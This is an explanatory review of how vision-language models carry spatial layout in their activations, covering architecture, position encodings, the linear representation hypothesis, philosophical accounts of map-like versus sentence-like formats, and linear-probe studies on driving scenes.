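# Interpreting spatial and visual content in vision-language model representations

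## How a vision-language model carries an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, for example to describe a photograph, read a document or answer a question about a scene. The network represents an image only as lists of numbers, called vectors. The vector it computes at a given layer for one piece of its input is an activation, and interpretability research tries to establish what information about the input the activations contain. Many interpretability tools come from the study of text-only language models, and they mostly detect things that a word or short phrase can name, such as "cup". An image also has a spatial layout, which includes the positions of objects and the distances and angles between them. Whether the borrowed tools can detect this layout depends on where and how a VLM stores it, so this section follows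 one image through the network.

Say the image shows a table with a cup towards the left and a book towards the right, and the question is "Is the cup left of the book?"

### From pixels to an answer

Most open VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, connected in sequence. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Haotian Liu and colleagues introduced LLaVA, a very simple version of this design in which one trained matrix connects a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model.

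Suppose the picture measures 320 by 320 pixels. Each pixel has one number each for red, green and blue, so the picture is a 320 × 320 × 3 array. The model cuts it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches, which gives 20 rows of 20 patches, or 400. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3), which a learned matrix turns into a vector of, say, 1,000 numbers.

The vision encoder then passes these 400 vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the patches exchange information by attention. For every pair of patches, the layer computes a score from one patch's "query" vector and the other's "key" vector. The scores become weights, and each patch receives a weighted sum of vectors computed from all the patches. After twenty or so layers, the array still has the shape 400 × 1,000, but the vector at the cup's patch describes much more than the 256 pixels it started from.

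A small network called the projector then converts each patch vector to the width of the language model, say 4,000 numbers. This produces 400 image tokens. The question becomes eight text tokens (seven words and a question mark), and the language model looks up a vector of 4,000 numbers for each. The model puts the image tokens before the text tokens, so the input is a 408 × 4,000 array.

In the language model, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The image tokens come before the question, so they cannot depend on it. The word "cup" can attend to all 400 image tokens but not to the word "book", which comes later, so the model can compare the two words only at "book" or after it. At the end, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix that gives a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and it answers "Yes" if that entry scores highest.

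Interpretability researchers often study LLaVA-1.5, a successor to the first LLaVA. Its actual dimensions are close to these round numbers. The dimensions in the table come from *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) and from the training details in *OnceSelect* (2026).

| Stage | Round example | LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters |
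|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 320 × 320 × 3 | 336 × 336 × 3 |
| Patches | 400, of 16 × 16 pixels | 576, of 14 × 14 pixels |
| Output of the vision encoder | 400 × 1,000 | 576 × 1,024 |
| Image tokens after the projector | 400 × 4,000 | 576 × 4,096 |
| Image tokens plus eight question tokens | 408 × 4,000 | 584 × 4,096 |

Newer models depart from this scheme. In the Qwen3-VL family, the projector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one image token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Each token then covers 32 by 32 pixels, so any finer position has to be encoded in the token's vector rather than by its place in the grid. Training has also changed. Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed text, images and video from the start, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes, though it still has a vision encoder that feeds image tokens into the text stream.

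Qwen3-VL is also an exception to the rule that the image enters the language model only once. It takes features from three intermediate layers of the vision encoder and adds them to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model, an arrangement adapted from an earlier model, DeepStack. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the answer depends on the image tokens at the input or on the features added later. They recoloured one object in a photograph, fed the recoloured version to either the input alone or the later entries alone, and asked about the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed when only the later entries received the new colour, and 5% when only the input did. In the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring only the input changed 65–74%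 of answers, and recolouring only the later entries changed none.

Location may take a different route from colour, even in the same model. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, swapped image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B to reverse the apparent order of objects. Swapping them at the input had no effect, but swapping them from layer 1 of the language model onward flipped the answer. This fits the idea that information about the order arrives partly through image features that enter after the input. The two experiments used different images and swaps, so the contrast with colour is only suggestive. Still, examining only the projector's output could miss something the model relies on.

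### Where a location can sit

If the cup is in row 10, column 5 of the 20 × 20 grid and the book is in row 10, column 15, the model could store these facts in at least three places.

One way a model can carry an object's location is through the grid of image tokens. If the content "cup" sits in the token that came from the cup's patch, that token's place in the grid already gives the location, so the vector doesn't need to encode it. Neo and colleagues tested how far this holds in LLaVA-1.5 by replacing selected image tokens with an average token and checking whether the model still named the object when it described the picture. When they replaced the tokens directly over the object, about 13 of the 576 on average, the model stopped naming the object in 33% of the images where it had named it before. When they also replaced the immediately adjacent tokens, about 33 in all, the figure rose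 to 72%. Replacing a similar number of random tokens, or of tokens that a standard attribution method rated as important, had less effect. This suggests that the content stays roughly where the object is, with a fair amount in the neighbouring tokens.

The network can use the grid only if it has information about where each token came from. Attention alone ignores order, so shuffling the 400 patch vectors in the vision encoder produces the same 400 results in the shuffled order. Model builders therefore add a position signal, in one of two ways.

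The older way is to add a vector for each position. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, write the resulting token at position *p* as

*x*ₚ = *s*ₚ + *P*ψ(*p*) + εₚ

where *s*ₚ is the content, ψ(*p*) is a code for the position that is the same for every image, *P* is a matrix that maps the code into the model's space, and εₚ is a small remainder. This is a simplification, as they say themselves, but a useful one: location here is a component of the vector, and one can hope to separate it from the content.

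The other way is rotary position encoding, which splits the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model multiplies a query at position *m* with a key at position *n*, position affects the score only through the difference *m* − *n*. A language model built for text numbers its tokens in a single line, and LLaVA-1.5 keeps this numbering. In the example, the cup is therefore image token 185, the book is 195, and the patch directly beneath the cup is 205, twice as far from the cup as the book is. Qwen3-VL instead gives each image token separate coordinates for time, height and width, and uses different coordinates to rotate different pairs of numbers. Its vision encoder uses both added vectors and a two-dimensional rotation.

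A position vector added to an activation stays there, where a researcher can look for it. Rotary encoding instead rotates the queries and keys while the model computes attention scores, so the rotation leaves no direct trace in the activation passed to the next layer. It affects that activation only through what attention writes there.

The third place is the text tokens. When the word "cup" draws on the cup's image token, it can copy the cup's location along with its content. Kang and colleagues report extracting this location component, which they call a spatial ID, from object words in 11 VLMs. By the middle layers, the answer to a question about left and right may therefore depend on text tokens, so searching only the image tokens at those layers could miss the relevant information.

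### One vector or several hundred

Some vision encoders produce a much smaller output, and results about them often appear in the same discussions. The best known is CLIP, released in 2021. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together so that the vector for a picture is similar to the vector for its own caption but not to the vectors for other captions. This training, called contrastive, compares one vector for the whole image with one vector for the whole caption, so the array of 400,000 numbers in the round-number example would have to shrink to about 1,000.

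Training does little to make a model keep the layout in that one vector. *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, reviews the reasons proposed in the What'sUp paper for such models' poor scores on its test of spatial relations. Only about 0.2% of training captions contained the relevant prepositions. A training batch will also hardly ever contain two captions that differ only in whether they say "on" or "under", so a model can match nearly every picture to its caption by knowing which objects are present.

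LLaVA uses CLIP as its vision encoder but is not necessarily as insensitive to layout. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that CLIP's encoder produces both a global vector and a vector for each patch, and that LLaVA-1.5 passes on the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. The image is therefore not compressed into a single vector. The patch vectors come from the same contrastive training, however, so they may still be somewhat insensitive to the spatial relations that prepositions describe, which would need to be measured. Because many papers call CLIP itself a vision-language model, it is especially important to check which output an experiment used.

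### Facts as directions

Most of the methods for reading activations rest on an assumption about how they hold facts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, which they summarise thus: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." A feature here is any property of the input, such as "contains a cup". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the claim as a formula. An activation *h* is a sum

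*h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ

in which each *a* is a fixed direction and each *z* says how strongly that feature is present. For any one input nearly all the *z* values are zero. The activation at the cup's token might be the "cup" direction, plus a bit of "white", plus a bit of "ceramic", and nothing from the many thousands of other directions.

Storing facts in this way does not guarantee that they can be read back as simply. To measure feature *i*, a linear probe takes the dot product of the activation and a vector *b*ᵢ. The measurement is accurate only if *b*ᵢ is nearly perpendicular to the directions of all the other features present, since otherwise those features affect the result. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most *k* features are present at once, the number of dimensions a model needs grows about in proportion to *k* when any decoding procedure is allowed, but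 about with the square of *k* when the decoder must be linear. They did not measure any VLM, but their theorem shows that, in principle, a linear probe could misread a location even if the model stores it as a direction.

The strong version of the hypothesis holds that all features are directions. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, such as the circle in which the text models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, including for spatial quantities. The text models LLaMA-2 and Pythia, for instance, represent the latitude and longitude of places linearly. But the weak version is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the data and the exact feature.

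A probe's accuracy can depend on exactly how the feature is defined. OthelloGPT is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations were right 62–75% of the time when distinguishing black pieces from white ones, but reached 99% when distinguishing "my" pieces from "your" pieces. For the cup, "in the left half of the image" and "to the left of the book" are likewise different features, and failing to find one is only weak evidence that the other is absent.

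### Information and use

An activation carries information about a fact if one can predict the fact from the activation better than by guessing. The model uses that information if its output depends on it. A researcher can test whether the information is present by training a probe and checking its accuracy on new images. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. The researcher replaces the activation *h*(*x*) from one image with *h*(*x*′) from another, leaves the rest of the computation alone, and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.

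Probing and intervention can give different results, as Cui and colleagues found in Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed the model three coloured squares in a row or a column and trained linear probes on the image tokens to tell which position each square occupied. The probes were almost perfect. But when the researchers exchanged the tokens of the left and right squares, in a way that kept the colours in place and reversed only the order, the model's answer did not reliably change. It flipped once they also exchanged the strips of background around the squares. The squares' tokens did contain position information, but the background held another copy, which was enough to preserve the original answer.

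A model can also hold information that its answers don't reflect. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) call an error a cognitive failure when a linear probe finds the relevant fact in the activations but the model still answers wrongly, and a perceptual failure when the probe does not find it. They note that by "not encoded" they mean "not linearly encoded", so when a probe fails, the fact may be missing or may be present in a form the probe cannot detect.

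A model might store information about the cup in the choice of token, an added position vector, the after-effects of a rotation, a strip of background, or a component of the word "cup". Any of these might form a curve where the hypothesis expects a straight line. Some of the information may be organized more like a map than a sentence. A standard sparse autoencoder, a widely used tool that splits each activation separately into a sum of directions, does not receive the token's row and column. Which of these forms of storage can a given method detect?

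## Sentences, maps and pictures as formats of internal content

To ask whether a method misses map-like information, one must first define what makes a list of numbers map-like. Philosophers have studied this question for paper maps and human minds, and several of their definitions also apply to neural networks.

### Content and format

In interpretability papers, "feature" can mean either a direction in activation space or the image property that the direction represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses philosophers' terms to separate the two, calling the direction the vehicle and what it represents the content. A vehicle's format is how its parts combine to determine its content. For example, a sentence and a sketch can both represent that a cup is to the left of a book, but in different formats.

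A representation's content isn't enough to identify its format. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, points out that one could turn any picture into an extremely long sentence by listing the colour of every pixel. The physical marks aren't enough either, since maps often have words on them. For Camp, format depends on how the marks work within a system, including how users read and manipulate them and how changing one part affects the content of the whole.

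Greenberg (2022), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, compares two rules for connecting the same set of marks to the same set of contents. A dial with five settings shows whether a tank holds 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 gallons. Under the first rule, the number of gallons is the angle in degrees divided by 45, so 90° means two gallons. The second rule pairs angles with volumes at random; for example, 90° means an empty tank, 180° means one gallon and 45° means two. Greenberg calls the first rule iconic and the second symbolic. A person who has learned what 0° and 45° mean can work out 90° under the iconic rule but has to look it up under the symbolic one.

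Sentences have a structure that philosophers call propositional, which Camp describes with four properties. It is digital, because it combines a few separate parts at a time, and universal, because almost any part can go with almost any other, so a cup can be cracked, expensive or a gift. It is asymmetrical, because the parts have different grammatical roles, so "the cup is left of the book" and "the book is left of the cup" differ in meaning. It is also recursive, because a whole sentence can become part of a longer one, as in "Ann doubts that the cup is left of the book".

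A map instead uses spatial relations among its parts to stand for spatial relations in the world. No part of the map means "left of", and placing a marker on it can only mean that the marked thing is at that place. Camp thinks it simpler to conclude that maps combine their parts by a different principle than sentences do, which explains why they are restricted to locations. If a map were treated as a set of sentences, that restriction would need a separate explanation.

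Pictures have stricter requirements than maps. On a common account, each part of a picture is itself a picture of part of the scene, so a picture of a pond can't easily show the pond's colour without also showing its shape and size. *Mapping the Visual Icon* (Clarke, 2021) examines this account and rejects it for early human vision. Unlike a picture, a seating plan with the name "Mariam" on it shows where Mariam sits but not what she looks like. In Greenberg's terms, the names on the plan are symbolic and their arrangement is iconic.

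Clarke rejects the picture account because of a mistake people make. People briefly shown a blue T, a green X and a red O sometimes reported a blue O. If early vision worked like a photograph, it should not combine one letter's colour with another's shape. Clarke proposes that it instead uses several maps, each recording one kind of feature at each location. He calls a map digital if it marks a feature at a location with an arbitrary symbol, such as one for "red here", and analogue if it uses a quantity that varies with the feature, as shading on a weather map varies with rainfall.

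A VLM's grid of image tokens resembles a set of maps, since each token comes from a known place in the image and its vector can hold values for several features. But engineers chose this arrangement, and the language model might not use it. By Camp's standard, the grid is a map for the model only if the model's processing depends on the arrangement in the right way.

### A log of a model's thoughts

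Much interpretability research looks for concepts, such as *cup* or *Golden Gate Bridge*. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) calls this conceptual interpretability and argues that it is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the complete proposition doesn't show whether the system believes it, has it as a goal or is only supposing it. Propositional interpretability would identify both the proposition and the system's attitude towards it. Similarly, finding *cup*, *book* and *left* in a model's representation of a table does not reveal which object is on the left.

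Chalmers sets the field a challenge he calls thought logging, which is to build a system that takes the computational facts about an AI and lists its attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. All the entries are sentences or close to it. Sentences suit chess moves well enough, but a log of a cluttered table would need a great many of them.

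Chalmers also allows for formats other than sentences. A mouse's map-like representation of places does not have the structure of a sentence, but it can still be true or false of the mouse's surroundings. Chalmers counts such map-like and pictorial states as "generalized propositional attitudes". One can specify their contents as a spatial structure, or as the set of possible worlds in which the map would be accurate. He accepts that a log may need new notation for contents that our language can't express, and suggests that it might use mathematical descriptions for perception. He leaves open what that notation would look like.

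A log made only of maps would have the opposite weakness. In *Mapping the minds of others*, Boyle imagines a creature that takes everyone else's mental states to be map-like. It would be good at tracking what others believe about the layout of their surroundings, but could attribute few beliefs of other kinds.

Current tools fall well short of either sort of log. Chalmers' main complaint about standard probes is that researchers have to train a separate one for each proposition, so they have to think of the proposition first. In the Othello work, one probe determined whether there was a black tile on square e4. When the researchers altered the activation so that the probe read "white", the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is good evidence about e4, but not about propositions the researchers didn't think to test. Training a probe also requires knowing whether the proposition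 is true in each training example, which is easy on a game board and harder in realistic cases.

Chalmers sees a partial remedy in work by Feng and colleagues (2024) on a text model. They trained one probe to find names and another to find countries, then matched names to countries by checking whether their vectors shared values in a particular subspace. This let them assemble propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for each. The researcher must still choose the categories and the relation.

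Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find their features without such a list. The largest one Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million features, about 100 of them active at a time, and just under half seemed interpretable. Chalmers thinks some features may correspond to whole propositions, but that it is "out of the question" that all propositions have one. He argues from the number of propositions rather than from an experiment, and simple arithmetic supports him. With 1,000 kinds of object, "left of" alone would need 999,000 features, one for each ordered pair of different kinds. He concludes that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts, and that another method is needed to establish how the concepts combine.

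### Three objects and six orderings

Suppose the table also holds a spoon, and each object has coordinates, the first counting from left to right and the second from bottom to top. The cup is at (1,3), the book at (4,2) and the spoon at (2,1). The three objects form three pairs, and each pair has a left/right ordering and an above/below ordering, for six orderings in total. The cup then moves to (5,0).

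| Pair | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and book | Cup is left of and above book | Cup is right of and below book |
| Cup and spoon | Cup is left of and above spoon | Cup is right of and below spoon |
| Book and spoon | Book is right of and above spoon | No change |

One move has changed four of the six orderings. A system that stored the orderings as separate sentences would have to find and rewrite four of them, while one that stored the coordinates would have to update two numbers.

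The difference grows with the number of objects. For *n* objects there are 2*n* coordinates and *n*(*n* − 1) pairwise orderings (left/right and above/below), so with ten objects, 20 coordinates fix 90 orderings, and moving one object can change 18 of them. Separate sentences can also contradict each other, while coordinates always describe a possible arrangement. The 45 left/right sentences for ten objects allow about 35 trillion combinations of true and false, but ten objects can stand in only 3,628,800 orders from left to right, so fewer than one combination in nine million is possible.

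This doesn't prove that an efficient system must use a map. Nine sentences, each comparing an object with its neighbour to the right, fix the whole left/right order if the system can reason that whatever is left of the spoon is also left of anything to the spoon's right. Nine more fix the vertical order. But unlike the coordinates, these 18 sentences give only the order of the objects and not the distances between them.

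The example also explains why a probe that decodes "left of" does not show that a model stores a sentence. Suppose an activation *h* contains the cup's horizontal position along one direction, *u*, and the book's along another, *v*, where *u* and *v* are perpendicular and have length 1. A linear probe can use the vector *v* − *u*:

(*v* − *u*) · *h* = *x*(book) − *x*(cup) = 4 − 1 = 3

The result is positive, so the probe classifies the cup as left of the book. After the move, the result is 4 − 5 = −1, and the probe's output is reversed. The probe is right every time, but it does the comparison itself, since the activation contains two positions and nothing that means "left of".

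### Can a map make a statement?

Some philosophers reject the contrast that Camp draws. She reports that Ian Pratt and, separately, Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi gave maps a formal semantics in which marks act as predicates, the parts of a sentence that attribute something to its subject. In Pratt's version, a symbol at map position (*x*, *y*) is true if the thing it stands for is at the corresponding place in the world. The whole map is true if all its symbols are true and it leaves out nothing of the kinds it marks.

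Camp agrees that these theories mostly give the right conditions for a map to be true, but not that they describe how maps work. If a marker were a predicate, the location under it would have to act as the name of a place. But a drugstore chain could draw one plan showing where to put the toothbrushes and order every branch to follow it. The plan makes sense before anyone has matched it to a building, so its locations are not names. Rescorla (2009) raises another objection in *Predication and cartographic representation*. Without "Jack", the rest of "Jack is hungry" is neither true nor false. But a map with a marker removed can still be true or false, and many people would read it as showing that what the marker stood for is absent.

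Aguilera, in *Heterogeneous inference with maps*, replies that both objections assume formal logic's notion of a predicate, an expression with an empty slot. She prefers a less demanding notion from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, on which predicating is just characterising the things one refers to. If someone writes the letter A above the letter B to show that one object is above another, the arrangement has the same function as the words "is above". On this notion maps do predicate, though Aguilera agrees that they can't express generalisations such as "every cup is on a table".

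Aguilera argues for the looser notion on the grounds that people reason with maps and sentences together. In one example, Sally has heard that a single journey between zones 1 and 2 of the London Underground costs £5.90 in cash. She sees on the map that Victoria is in zone 1 and Brixton in zone 2, and concludes that her journey will cost £5.90. Neither the sentence nor the map is enough by itself, and Aguilera sees no reason to assume that Sally first translates the map into sentences.

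Much of this dispute is about what to call a "predicate". Both sides accept that a map can represent a relation through the arrangement of its parts, with no separate symbol for it. Aguilera's example still matters for interpreting VLMs, because a VLM that correctly answers "Is the cup left of the book?" has combined a sentence with information from an image, much as Sally did. A verbal question and answer are therefore no evidence that the model represents the layout in words.

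### The distinction in a vector space

An activation is a list of numbers with no spatial layout, so it can't be a map in the way a sheet of paper can. Camp's definition doesn't require a spatial layout, because it concerns how a representation works, and physically different things can work in the same way. Clarke's maps of early vision likewise need only a "functional space", in which relations between the parts mirror relations between places. Camp limits her own argument to external, physical maps, so applying it to neural networks extends it beyond her claims.

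Under the linear representation hypothesis, the activation for the table might be a sum of the directions "cup", "left" and "book". Addition ignores order, so the sum is the same whichever object is on the left. It lacks the grammatical roles that Camp's definition of a proposition requires, and it resembles a list of keywords more than a sentence unless the model also binds each object to its role, for example with the subspace that Feng and colleagues used.

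A direction can, however, be map-like. If its strength rises steadily as an object moves to the right, it follows the same kind of rule as Greenberg's iconic dial. A map-like code can therefore be linear. The spatial IDs that Kang and colleagues extracted from object words are linear components of activations, but they could still be map-like. A linear probe would easily find such a code, though a researcher who looked only for nameable features could mistake it for a switch that means "on the right".

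Formats can also mix within a single vector. The vector for the word "cup" might carry the object's identity as an arbitrary code and its location as two graded quantities, much as a seating plan combines names with positions. The distinction between formats still holds, but it applies to how the model uses one part of an activation for one kind of content, and it comes in degrees. Williams and colleagues note that, on some philosophical theories, a state gets its content from a structural match between internal activity and the world. In a model with 4,000 numbers per token, however, such a match is easy to find by accident, because a linear fit to fewer than 4,000 images can usually reproduce any coordinates. For the match to be meaningful, it must also hold for new images, and the model must use it.

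### How to recognise a map-like code

In a map-like code, places that are close together in the image should have more similar vectors than places further apart. A model could store location perfectly without this property, for example by giving each of 400 patches its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Any two of these vectors are √2 apart, whether the patches are neighbours or in opposite corners. This is a list of arbitrary codes, like Greenberg's symbolic dial. A linear probe trained on all 400 patches could still read off the column without error by giving each direction a weight equal to its column number, so success in decoding coordinates does not by itself show that the code is a map.

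A store of orderings can also look like a map to a probe. If ten objects are placed uniformly at random, an object's rank from left to right has a correlation of about 0.90 with its position, so a probe could estimate positions fairly well from ranks alone. To tell the two apart, one can move the book from (4,2) to (8,2) while the cup and spoon stay in place. None of the six orderings changes, but the distance between cup and book grows from about 3.2 to 7.1. A map-like code has to reflect this new distance, which a pure store of orderings can't represent.

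Errors can also be evidence of format. Clarke notes that people confuse the features of two objects more often when the objects are close together, as a slightly noisy map would predict. A similar test for a VLM would add a little noise to the location code and check where the model then places the cup. If the code is map-like, the cup should land near its true position, whereas with arbitrary codes a mistake could put it anywhere. Reaction times, another classic source of evidence about people, are less useful for VLMs. People take longer to match two shapes when the angle between them is larger, but a VLM runs through the same number of layers for each token whatever the angle.

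Another sign of a map is that one change updates many relations. A researcher could change only the cup's encoded location, from (1,3) to (5,0), and then ask about all six orderings. If the model uses a map, four answers should flip and the two about the book and spoon should stay the same. Edits to stored facts often do not carry over to every related answer. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome in the text model GPT-J. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Correct updating would still not prove that the code is a map, because a model that stored the sentence "the cup is at (1,3)" and could do the comparisons would pass the same test. A failure would not rule out a map either, because the researcher might have left a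 second copy of the location unchanged.

Interpolation can distinguish a map from that sentence. Under an iconic rule, someone who knows some of the settings can work out the others. A probe trained without examples from the middle columns of an image should therefore still read those columns correctly if the code is map-like, but would fail if each column had an arbitrary code. Researchers can also test the model itself by averaging the vectors for a cup in column 5 and a cup in column 15 and inserting the result. If the code is map-like, the model should behave as though the cup were in column 10. Averaging is appropriate only if the code runs along a straight line. If positions lie along a curve, the average of two points can fall off the curve, so researchers have to interpolate along it instead.

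The choice of question matters in this last test. If the book is in column 10, a model that places the cup near column 10 and a model that gives columns 5 and 15 equal probability may both give "yes" and "no" similar probabilities when asked whether the cup is left of the book. If the book is in column 8, the first model should answer "no", because it places the cup to the right of the book, while the second should still give both answers similar probabilities.

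## Linear probes for visual and spatial properties

Much of the evidence about the spatial content of VLM activations comes from linear probes. Training one takes little more than a few hundred labelled images and an ordinary regression, but its score depends heavily on which tokens the researcher reads and how they combine them. These choices can make a probe for a cup's location fail by discarding the location, or succeed by supplying it.

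### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a VLM records which side of the table a cup is on. They collect images with the cup on the left or right and label each one. Ideally the two sets differ in nothing else, since a probe will use any difference that predicts the label. If most of the left-hand cups were in kitchens, the probe could score well by detecting kitchens.

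Researchers then run every image through the model and save the activations at the chosen layer. An image of 400 tokens gives 400 vectors, but a standard probe needs one vector per image. Researchers can average the vectors for all the image tokens, average only those for the tokens that cover the cup, or use the vector for the last token of the prompt, which can contain information from all earlier tokens.

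Call the resulting vector *h*. For a property with two values, the usual probe is logistic regression, which estimates

*P*(left) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the number *b* until the estimate is high for left-hand cups and low for right-hand ones. For a quantity, such as the column *y* that the cup is in, ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

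Σ(*y* − *w* · *h* − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

summed over the training images. The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises large weights, by an amount that λ controls. Repeating this at every layer gives a profile of where in the network the property becomes readable.

Probes should be judged only by their accuracy on images they were not trained on, and those images should not share incidental details with the training images. In their study of driving scenes, Theodoridis and colleagues trained the probes for most tasks on eight simulated towns and tested them on another, so that the probes could not rely on recognising a street from training.

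Guessing is right half the time with two classes and a fifth of the time with five. To compare such tasks, they rescaled each accuracy *a* using the chance level *c*:

*a*′ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.2 on a two-class task and 0.5 on a five-class task.

As a control, some studies train the same probe on shuffled labels. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) did this for LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, on tasks that included counting and spatial arrangement, and the probes did poorly, as expected. This test is weak because no probe can predict random labels for new images better than chance. It mainly catches mistakes such as near-identical images in the training and test sets. It can't show whether a probe trained on the true labels relied on an object, such as a cup, or on the scene around it, such as a kitchen.

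### What averaging removes

In a simple example, a picture has only two image tokens, one for the left half and one for the right. The vectors *r* and *b* stand for red and blue, and the model adds the position vectors *p*₁ and *p*₂ to the left and right tokens.

| Image | Left token | Right token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red left, blue right | *r* + *p*₁ | *b* + *p*₂ | (*r* + *b* + *p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2 |
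| Blue left, red right | *b* + *p*₁ | *r* + *p*₂ | (*r* + *b* + *p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2 |

The averages are identical, so no probe on the average can tell the images apart, however complicated the probe is. The layer still contains the difference. If the researcher keeps the tokens in order, a probe can take the dot product of the left token with *r* − *b* and ignore the right one. When all four vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the result is 1 for the first image and −1 for the second.

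The average can distinguish the images only if an earlier layer has bound colour to place. Say that layer adds to each token a further vector *c*, which depends on both the colour and the position. The two averages then differ by half of

*c*(red, left) + *c*(blue, right) − *c*(blue, left) − *c*(red, right)

If *c* is only a colour vector plus a position vector, the differences cancel and the averages are again identical. They differ only if the vector for "red on the left" contains something beyond that sum. A probe that succeeds on averages has therefore detected a computed combination of colour and position, whereas a probe on ordered tokens may have detected only a colour in a known slot.

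Theodoridis and colleagues used both kinds of readout. The first averages all the image tokens. The second, which they call region-pooling, averages the tokens from the left and right parts of the image separately, then joins the two averages into one vector of twice the length. They describe a property as explicitly encoded if a probe can decode it from the overall average, and as implicitly encoded by the spatial structure if a probe can decode it only from the joined vector.

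"Implicitly" here means that the grid of tokens carries the location, which the researcher makes available to a linear probe by splitting the grid into regions and averaging the tokens in each. For example, the probe can find which side of the road a pedestrian is on by comparing how strongly "pedestrian" is represented in the two averages. The language model also receives the tokens with their positions, so it could make the same comparison, but a high region-pooled score is not evidence that it does.

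### Driving scenes that differ in one fact

With the driving simulator CARLA, Theodoridis and colleagues could render scenes that were identical except for one fact. They studied four properties, with two tasks for each:

- presence: whether there is a pedestrian, or a traffic barrel, ahead
- count: how many pedestrians, or barrels, there are, from zero to four
- spatial relationship: which of a truck's blinkers is on, and which side of the road a pedestrian is walking on
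- orientation: whether a pedestrian, or a bicycle, is moving left or right

They placed the object at distances from 5 to 50 metres and made 500 images per class at each distance. The models, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters, were Ovis2.5-2B, InternVL3.5-2B, Qwen3-VL-2B, two training stages of VST-3B (trained for spatial reasoning), and DriveFusionQA (tuned for driving).

Object presence was the easiest property to decode. Probe accuracy was at chance in the first layers of the vision encoder and nearly perfect by its middle or late layers, for objects up to 20 metres away. Count emerged in later layers. In Ovis2.5 at 10 metres, the rescaled accuracy for pedestrian count rose from 68% at layer 12 of the language model to 88% at layer 16.

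The pattern was much sharper for the truck's blinkers. Probes on the overall average did hardly better than chance throughout the vision encoder, then rose from roughly 10% to 90% (again rescaled) within one or two middle layers of the language model. Region-pooled probes had already reached about 85% in Ovis2.5's encoder and 73% in Qwen3-VL's at 5 metres. The encoder therefore passed on information about where a blinker was lit, and the language model later produced an activation that separates "left" from "right". That activation need not be in the image tokens, because the language-model probes also received the last token of the prompt. By the middle layers, the model may have used the question to retrieve the blinker's position and stored the answer in that token.

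Already in the encoder, probes on the overall average could predict the pedestrian's side of the road, with up to 76% accuracy in Ovis2.5. By the argument about *c*, the encoder must have combined "pedestrian" with "left" to some extent, unless pedestrians on the two sides also looked slightly different. Region-pooled probes were almost perfect at short distances.

Orientation was the hardest property to probe. Probes on the overall average could not read the pedestrian's direction well at any layer of any model. The bicycle's direction was easier to read, probably because the bicycle is larger, and region-pooled probes could read it well from the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL at short range. But this signal did not become strong and explicit in the language model, as the blinker signal had. Training on spatial reasoning or driving made little difference to any of these patterns.

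The next table gives unscaled accuracies for two of the models at the shortest distance. The encoder probe reads the last layer of the vision encoder, and the final probe reads only the last token at the last layer of the language model. Chance is 20% for counting and 50% for the other tasks.

| Task | Qwen3-VL-2B: answer | Encoder probe | Final probe | InternVL3.5-2B: answer | Encoder probe | Final probe |
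|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrel present | 100% | 96% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 100% |
| Number of barrels | 88% | 87% | 98% | 74% | 74% | 96% |
| Truck's blinker | 100% | 53% | 100% | 50% | 54% | 100% |
| Pedestrian's side of the road | 100% | 74% | 100% | 98% | 73% | 98% |
| Pedestrian's direction | 45% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 56% | 63% |
| Bicycle's direction | 40% | 80% | 75% | 50% | 70% | 79% |

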